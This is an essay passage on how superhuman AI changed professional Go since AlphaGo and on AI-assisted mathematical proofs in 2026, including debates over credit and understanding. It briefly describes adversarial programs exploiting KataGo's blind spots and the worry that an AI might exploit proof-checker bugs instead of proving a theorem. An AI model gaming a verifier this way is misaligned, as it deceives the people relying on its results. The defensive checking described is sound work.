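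Outside the laboratory, automation may have the opposite effect. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* notes that prejudice is high in the countries that are automating fastest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes how competition for jobs strains relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Although reading about robots may make all humans seem alike, a worker who has just lost a job to one may see other workers mainly as competitors.

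### From questionnaires to a civilisation's self-image

The experiments are reasonably good evidence that news about AI can shift which traits people call human, at least for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence about how a civilisation sees itself. Participants rated traits that researchers had chosen, usually right after reading a short text. Someone who gives love a higher score on a questionnaire may not spend more time with their family or change what they teach their children.

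Short experiments could also miss slow changes, as the month-long study of beliefs about consciousness shows, and the effects they do find could fade as people get used to AI. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they ask whether regular users still feel threatened. They also expect AI to acquire more of the traits that people now call distinctively human. Their list of distinctive traits included a sense of humour, which many people would probably hesitate to include today.

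To measure a lasting change, researchers would have to ask the same questions for decades in several countries, and compare people who grew up with capable AI with those who did not. They would also need to study behaviour, such as what schools teach and which work people respect. Until then, the best evidence may come from people who built their lives around a skill and then saw machines surpass them, as professional Go players did in 2016.

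## Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have spent the last ten years practising a game that machines play far better than any of them. In Go, which originated in China, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them completely.

Computers mastered chess mainly by calculating ahead through enormous numbers of moves. As Fortune (2016) explained, this works less well in Go because there are so many possible moves. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. A chess program can also roughly judge a position by counting the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on stones all over the board. Strong players often felt that a shape was good without being able to prove it, so many people thought Go required an intuition that computers lacked. *The presentation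 of self in the age of ChatGPT* quotes the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, who, a few years before he played a computer, called Go "incomparably more subtle and intelligent" than chess.

### Two moves that surprised the experts

DeepMind's program AlphaGo imitated this intuition with two neural networks. One learned from human games which moves were promising, and the other estimated who would win from a given position. The program could then focus its search on a tiny fraction of the possible moves. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee, who had won 18 international titles.

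AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, almost all of whom said no human would play it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and he lost the game. He said he had believed AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of AlphaGo's engineers called it "really a very, very simple program". Both could be right, since a simple procedure can find a move that experts consider original.

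After losing three games, Lee played his own famous move, the 78th of the fourth game, wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's. The program had rated this move about as unlikely as a human would have rated move 37, and it replied badly. Lee won and, according to Fortune, told reporters that he would not trade the victory "for anything else in the world". Later analysis found a reply that would have defeated the move, so it worked because AlphaGo misjudged it. AlphaGo won the fifth game and the match, 4–1.

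A stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. According to Fortune (2017), Ke thought AlphaGo had played almost like a person the year before but now played "like the God of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* notes that a few months later, a successor that had learned only by playing itself beat that version 89–11.

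### Why Lee stopped

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". His age may also have contributed, since he was past the usual peak for Go players, but *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (연, 2026) attributes his decision largely to how AI had changed what it meant to be a professional. A top player used to be both the best competitor and the best source of knowledge about the game. After 2016, people could still compete with one another, but anyone could use a program to find the best move.

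Lee Se-dol has since lectured at universities, designed board games and appeared on television. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes his new reality series, "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", in which he tries jobs that AI cannot yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks.

Some of Lee's comments about AI are positive. Shin, Kim and colleagues begin their study of Go players by quoting his remark that AlphaGo made him question human creativity but also realise "that I must study Go more". At the AI World 2026 event in September, he described the skill gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's top-ranked player, as the difference between heaven and earth. He thought Go had shown how quickly people improve when they learn from AI.

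Some active players find the machine's superiority motivating. Excerpts posted on the forum TalkChess (2026) quote one of the strongest, who says he "can't be so arrogant" with AI around and that it gives him a reason to keep improving. Lee cited the same superiority as a reason to stop. Younger players may react differently because they chose their careers, or at least built them, knowing they would never be the best at Go.

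### Whether professionals play better

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person, to simulate 10,000 game patterns. A move scored higher the less it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's preferred move.

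The quality of play changed little over the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply once players could learn from superhuman programs. Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016 and 2017, that move came earlier in the game.

Before then, new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than comparable familiar ones. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09. New moves were still no better on average than familiar ones, so novelty can explain only part of the improvement.

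A comparison over time can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides further evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, unlike players who had access. Army life may also have interfered with their practice, though the timing of the wider improvement is consistent with AI being the cause. The paper also describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with young players gaining the most.

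#### Learning or memorising

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the program's moves, which would make the improvement less impressive. About 60% of the moves in their data differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, and moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

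The Go teacher Ashe disputes that this amounts to better understanding, arguing in *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026) that all the improvement comes before move 60 and that play in the decisive later stages has not improved. Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves, so their data cannot refute this. Their tests do rule out simple memorisation of whole sequences, but a player could still have learned shapes the program often plays without understanding why they work. A reader of the essay suggests more charitably that people can learn AI's ideas most easily in the opening.

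KataGo's preferred move is also not always the best one for a human player, because it may require a follow-up that only KataGo would find. In that case, a person might do better with a simpler move.

### More novelty and more uniformity

MIT Technology Review's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* reports that players now train to copy AI's moves as closely as they can, even moves they don't understand, instead of inventing their own. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a Go AI.

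This is compatible with the finding that play has become more novel, because the two measures use different comparisons. Shin and colleagues compared each game with earlier ones, so a whole generation could abandon the old openings and still play alike, using moves that were new to Go but familiar to everyone who studies with KataGo. However, novelty also rose among moves that KataGo would not have chosen, so some of the new moves were players' own.

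Shin Jin-seo is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like AI. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that he chooses the same move as AI over 37% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which moves it covers. In a study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, about 40% of opening moves matched KataGo's choice, even though most of the moves studied were played before AlphaGo.

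It is also unclear whether AI has made players more equal. According to the MIT Technology Review feature, it has narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings. Lee thinks the best players make better use of AI and have pulled further ahead, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). Both could be true if AI has made openings more alike and games are now decided after the opening.

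### Prizes, players and cheating

People still pay to watch humans play. In June 2026 the Chinese player Wang Xinghao won the LG Cup and 300 million won (roughly $200,000), while the runner-up, Shin Min-jun, received 100 million. Star News Korea (2026) reports that each player won one of the first two games of the final by half a point, and that both games lasted more than 300 moves. A program could have pointed out mistakes throughout without making the result any less uncertain. In 2023 Shin Jin-seo's annual prize money passed a billion won for the fourth year running, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*. But the earnings of a few champions don't show how ordinary professionals are doing.

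*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the programs a boon to Go, because Lee's defeat made more people aware of the game and the programs are excellent teaching tools. Its database includes 31,559 games that 1,852 people played in the years after AlphaGo, so professional play clearly did not stop, though public attention does not necessarily bring a lasting increase in players.

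Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that more women are climbing the ranks because access to training has become more equal. AI has also made the best players less intimidating. In the excerpts on TalkChess, a player who used AI to analyse the moves of leading men says she now knows they make mistakes too.

Cheating is harder to measure. Ashe estimates that about half the students at one online Go school used AI in at least one practice game and that a tenth used it habitually, although the games carried no prizes or ratings. Many got stuck on a difficult move and glanced at a program already running on another screen. They often still felt that they were making the artistic decisions themselves. These are one teacher's estimates, but they are evidence of a less visible loss than Lee's, because the students stopped doing what they had come to practise. Simple camera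 checks prevented almost all cheating in important online tournaments, although a determined cheat could have evaded them.

### Chess since 1997

Chess players have been in the same situation for longer. After Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, he accused its makers of cheating and maintained this for nearly 20 years. Yet human chess became a popular online spectator sport, while Ashe writes that only a few hundred enthusiasts follow the yearly computer championship. Spectators evidently care about rivalry and nerves as well as the quality of the moves.

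Chess players also memorise long sequences of computer moves and sometimes flounder when an opponent deviates from them. According to Ashe, chess websites have taken cheating more seriously, using automated detection and being more willing to punish players. The comparison suggests that how well a game copes with superior machines depends partly on its institutions. But chess survived for much the same reason as Go, that people enjoy watching other people play, so it is not independent evidence about work in general.

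### What "superhuman" leaves out

No human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap gives the program odds of more than 1,600 to 1 of beating a human. But these ratings come from games against opponents who are trying to play well, so they do not measure how well the program would do against someone looking for a flaw.

*Champion Model Is No Go* describes how researchers trained a program to beat KataGo with moves that even a middling human could counter. The program won by getting KataGo to treat the game as won and end it too early. Researchers then found a more serious flaw in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a ring. In 2023 an amateur learned to exploit it and won almost every game, without a computer's help during play.

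Developers have since trained KataGo on positions of this kind. A reader who reviewed the later research for the discussion of Ashe's essay concluded that more training or a different design could stop particular attacks, but that researchers could still find new ones. KataGo is therefore superhuman in normal play but can be worse than an amateur in positions that almost never arise there. This should worry anyone who wants to rely on such a system for something important, because a system that performs superbly on average can still fail absurdly.

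The discovery of KataGo's weaknesses is less reassuring about controlling a superintelligence. Researchers found them by having another program play against KataGo repeatedly, which was possible because KataGo was freely available and losing to it did no harm.

#### A victory with two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone handicap. The handicap was the most important condition of the match, but PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits it. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap's value at about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

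Even so, few people in Go had expected Shin to win the match, according to Yonhap. Earlier games between programs and top professionals had mostly been casual, with little time or money at stake, according to an interview in Lantz's *Go Lives*. Shin lost the first game badly, then avoided complicated fights and protected his lead in the other two. 羊城晚报 notes that a person facing AI tends to assume it has already worked out any fight it starts. The machine's reputation thus affects how people play before the machine has shown its strength in that position.

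### Why a game is an easy case

After AlphaGo, players who wanted to beat other people, or simply enjoyed playing, could continue with better teachers than before, but those who wanted to discover the best way to play had to accept that a machine was better at it. This was a large part of why Lee retired, and neither the LG Cup's prize money nor the improvement in professional moves removes that reason.

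People play Go for its own sake, so a machine that plays better does not make their playing pointless. Few other activities are protected in this way. Most customers who need a contract translated, for example, do not care whether a person enjoyed translating it. AI also surpassed Go players at only one skill, and they could still take pride in others, as Lee did when he began designing games, but a superintelligence would surpass people at game design too.

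The ten years after AlphaGo are evidence against the idea, suggested by some versions of the dethronement thesis, that being surpassed must destroy a human practice. They don't show whether people could stay in charge of a system that acted outside the game, because the Go programs never competed with people for control. KataGo, for example, does not pursue prize money, cannot change the rules and stops when someone closes the program.

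## Mathematicians in 2026

People who use mathematics seldom care who proved it, so mathematicians are less protected from superior machines than Go players are. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the result. OpenAI followed with its Navier–Stokes solution in September and its 722 papers in October. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), those papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that are wrong.

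On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the Navier–Stokes result would have been huge news on any other day.

### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. For one million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million cannot exceed about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Roughly the first half of the digits in the estimate for 10^100 would then be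 correct. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had instead found a lesser result about the zeta function. The November proof took Alpöge and Claude months of work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in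 the argument.

He released 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. His attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling that version an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

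1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

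They used several checkers because AI had become good at finding bugs in them, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI try this without being told to, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false one, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

On November 25 Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed all his checks too. He is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft derives the hypothesis from 13 other statements, none of which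 it proves outright. Mathematicians know from the proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they are still working out why.

### A counterexample in five pages

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. The plane through the equator is another.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on the standard Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space, which always qualify. This space is an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. A bounded linear operator is a transformation that respects addition and scaling and cannot stretch anything by more than some fixed factor. With complex numbers and any finite number of dimensions above one, the answer is yes, but in infinitely many dimensions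 the question stayed open for decades.

On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, that the company's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. On this account, people posed the question and supplied decades of earlier work, but they only checked the new argument.

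A specialist can read five pages in an afternoon, even if fully understanding them takes longer. The complaint that AI produces unreadable mathematics is fair for the first version of the Riemann proof, but not for everything AI proves.

### The medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

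The declaration describes famous problems as landmarks. Until recently, solving one almost always required a new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. A solved problem was therefore good evidence that people had understood something new. AI can now supply the solution without any of this. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and they warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could undermine that understanding.

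The claim that a solution no longer shows that anyone understands it has proved correct. In November, mathematicians accepted a proof that nobody could explain. The prediction that mass-produced solutions will reduce understanding is less certain. It could come true if doctoral students run out of suitable problems, or if researchers stop sharing ideas because someone with an AI might finish them first. Klainerman writes that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, described his own field as "annihilated" by OpenAI's October release. But Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, says the same release made very little progress on the main problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of connected conjectures centred on number theory. He adds that solving all of them would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

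In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) recalls how people looking for one book in a library used to find a better one beside it, a benefit that disappeared when articles went online. The comparison with mathematics is apt but doesn't settle much, because research survived the loss of browsing, and nobody knows whether it would survive the loss of open problems.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that universities have always counted papers. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to propose a different way to hire and reward people.

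*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that using AI on famous problems is not itself the harm, since anyone with access to the models can now do it. A voluntary halt by the AI companies would therefore be less useful, but they could still write readable papers and credit earlier work. OpenAI has since announced an independent group of mathematicians to advise it, partly on how to communicate new results.

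### Who gets the credit

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and colleagues, came out in June with the backing of the International Mathematical Union. More than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose which tools they used and says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems".

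Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. It also reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution by late November. That share probably understates how many mathematicians use AI, because some won't admit it. It doesn't measure how much AI contributed, since a paper counts whether a model checked a calculation or found the whole proof.

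Part of the trouble is that an author gets credit for a result and also answers for its mistakes. Naming Claude as the author may most accurately describe who found the invariant subspace argument, but Claude cannot answer for an error the way a professor can. A company can answer for one, though its signature doesn't show which employees did what. Papers could avoid this by stating separately who or what found the argument and which people vouch for it.

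Lean makes it much easier to vouch for a proof, but it doesn't check whether a paper credits the right people. Calegari calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" and says they break the community's rules on attribution. Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind his and Alpöge's Navier–Stokes work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years on it. According to Klainerman, Buckmaster also says he felt pressure to release results before he could turn the generated proofs into readable arguments. If credit goes to whoever first completes a proof, people with a good idea but no AI company behind them have a reason to keep the idea to themselves.

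### First-hand accounts

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow was halfway through a blog post about Lean when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), he calls the result "an incredible accomplishment" and says he is still trying to understand what happened.

Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years, according to Torres. In a blog post on November 25, Aaronson described an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum interactive proofs. It would have been one of the best results in the field a year earlier, but he had almost forgotten it within days. The medallists worry that people won't understand AI's theorems, and Aaronson's experience suggests that people may also forget them.

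In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes losing one of the main reasons for his group's work. The group, based in Cambridge, has tried to make computers prove theorems by first working out how people do it, but language models now prove theorems without its insights. Gowers still thinks the question of how people prove theorems is worth studying.

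Klainerman, by contrast, welcomes AI in his own work. He uses it to test examples and develop approaches he suggests, and he would like a model that could carry his ideas through to a complete proof. That would leave him the part he enjoys most, finding the concepts that unify what he knows. But he is an established professor, and he worries about doctoral students. They usually start by extending other people's work, and now that AI can do this for them, they may never learn to work independently.

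### What mathematics is for

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, comes closest to saying that only results matter. In his response, published alongside Doğan's, he argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, so verified machine proofs give them more to build on. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Finding a ship's longitude once took exceptional skill, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

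The satellites are a poor example, because they work only as long as some people understand orbits and clocks very well. Klainerman also notes that physicists and engineers mostly use mathematical theories and seldom need the exact theorems, let alone the proofs. Results without new concepts would therefore disappoint many people who use mathematics. Nguyen's view fits some cases better, such as a faster algorithm, which saves time even if nobody knows why it works.

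Gowers has a different objection to the declaration. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who, like him, want to understand in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the problem-solvers that their temperament was wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, is in a similar position. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as saying that for many people the main enjoyment of mathematics "comes through problem solving".

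Mathematics may also be worth doing for its own sake. One mathematician quoted by the University of Edinburgh develops ideas without AI, comparing them to children who need years of care. Gowers gives the example of trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by 6 each time. He noticed that nth powers always lead to a constant in this way, and that the constant is n! (n factorial). This didn't prove the theorem, but he later understood such sequences far better than he would have if a teacher had explained them.

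Gowers tells the story to show how much people learn by trying, which the medallists also stress. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that and still learned from working on it. An AI's solution therefore need not take that benefit away, but it may take away the motive, since few adults would spend ten years on a problem if they could look up the answer.

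Mathematics done for its own sake is safe from any machine, but it gives governments less reason to pay for thousands of professors. *Calabi-Yau at 50* repeats a joke from 2025 that mathematics might one day become more like the humanities. Governments also fund the humanities, but less generously.

### Klainerman's two questions

In the essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement and answers no to both parts of the title.

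On extinction, he compares a self-improving AI to artificial life. Chemists have made many of a cell's components, but after seventy years they still cannot assemble them into something that lives and reproduces. The components of a self-improving AI might likewise fail to sustain one another. He also asks what loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce, could lead from Newton's physics to Einstein's. He thinks the urgent dangers come from people who use AI to manipulate others, concentrate power or exercise force, although he accepts that failures of control matter too.

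An obvious reply to the question about loss functions is that evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, not for physics, and still produced Einstein. The comparison with artificial life has a different weakness, which is that a self-improvement loop can include people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof, calling it the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including building better AI. The proof shows how far AI can go when it can check its own work, but the same methods may work more slowly on AI research because a large training run takes months, while a computer can check a Lean proof in hours.

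On obsolescence, Klainerman argues that a proof only confirms a discovery. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained which equations can be solved this way by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman holds his own work to the same standard. He and his colleagues took well over two thousand pages to prove that rotating black holes are stable, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why.

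He is unimpressed by OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution for the same reason. The solution uses a specially designed outside force, which the prize rules allow, and he thinks it teaches little about real fluids. He thinks AI does well inside existing fields, where people have already supplied the questions and concepts, but that creating new fields remains a human task. He calls it irresponsible of Tsimerman to predict that AI will soon also propose conjectures and insightful definitions.

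Klainerman convincingly describes the work that remains after a proof, but he is not convincing about who will do it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that solving open problems already takes ingenuity and says there is no reason why AI could not go on to create new fields. Tsimerman himself thinks a machine that could answer every question would be unlikely to lack creativity.

### A principle or a retreat

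Experiments suggest that people who read about AI put more weight on the human traits it seems to lack. Mathematicians might be doing the same when they say that understanding was always the point of mathematics.

The history mostly supports them, because some mathematicians were judging proofs by the understanding they give long before a machine could threaten their jobs. When a computer helped to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, some complained that the proof explained nothing. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that the mathematician's task is to advance human understanding. Gowers described his spectrum 25 years ago.

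Mathematicians sincerely believed in understanding, but their institutions rewarded proofs and papers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Riemann hypothesis and nothing for explaining the solution, and departments, as Doğan says, counted papers. While proofs were scarce, mathematicians could reward them and assume that understanding would follow, so they rarely needed to act on the principle they are now being held to.

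People who say that understanding is the aim of mathematics are stating a value, which no theorem can refute. If they defend that value by predicting that only people can supply new concepts, a machine could prove the prediction wrong next year. Their appeal to understanding becomes a retreat if they then make a new prediction each time the old one fails.

Sceptics can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds. Klainerman names a problem he considers far beyond both people and AI, which is to show that fluids without an outside force behave smoothly from all but exceptional starting conditions. In his December post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow stood by his prediction that he won't live to see a proof that P differs from NP, "by man or machine". Such a proof would show that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.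 It would be a good test of Klainerman's view because researchers have shown that several known methods cannot produce it, so an AI that succeeded would probably have needed a new idea.

### If AI explains better

Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding". By that standard, a machine that explained the Riemann proof brilliantly would contribute greatly to mathematics, because people would understand more than before, even if none of them had worked out the explanation.

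AI that could explain mathematics well would be less welcome to mathematicians who hoped that explaining would remain their job. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" the academic credit that new proofs have had, which would reward what mathematicians say they value. But a written explanation, like a proof, is only a proxy for a person's understanding, and it would stop being a reliable one once AI could write it. Rubinstein is already writing his guide with AI. Universities would then have to test understanding directly, for instance by asking a candidate to defend an argument aloud and say what should come next. Klainerman suggests oral examinations for students because AI can do their written homework.

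Some truths may also have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. The Riemann proof shrank by more than 99% in five days, but nobody knows how much shorter it can get, or whether 76,000 lines of code contain an idea that could be explained in a lecture. Nguyen points out that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, which no single mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians accept it because different people understand different parts. If AI's proofs cannot be divided up this way, even the best explainer would leave people with facts they can use but not understand.
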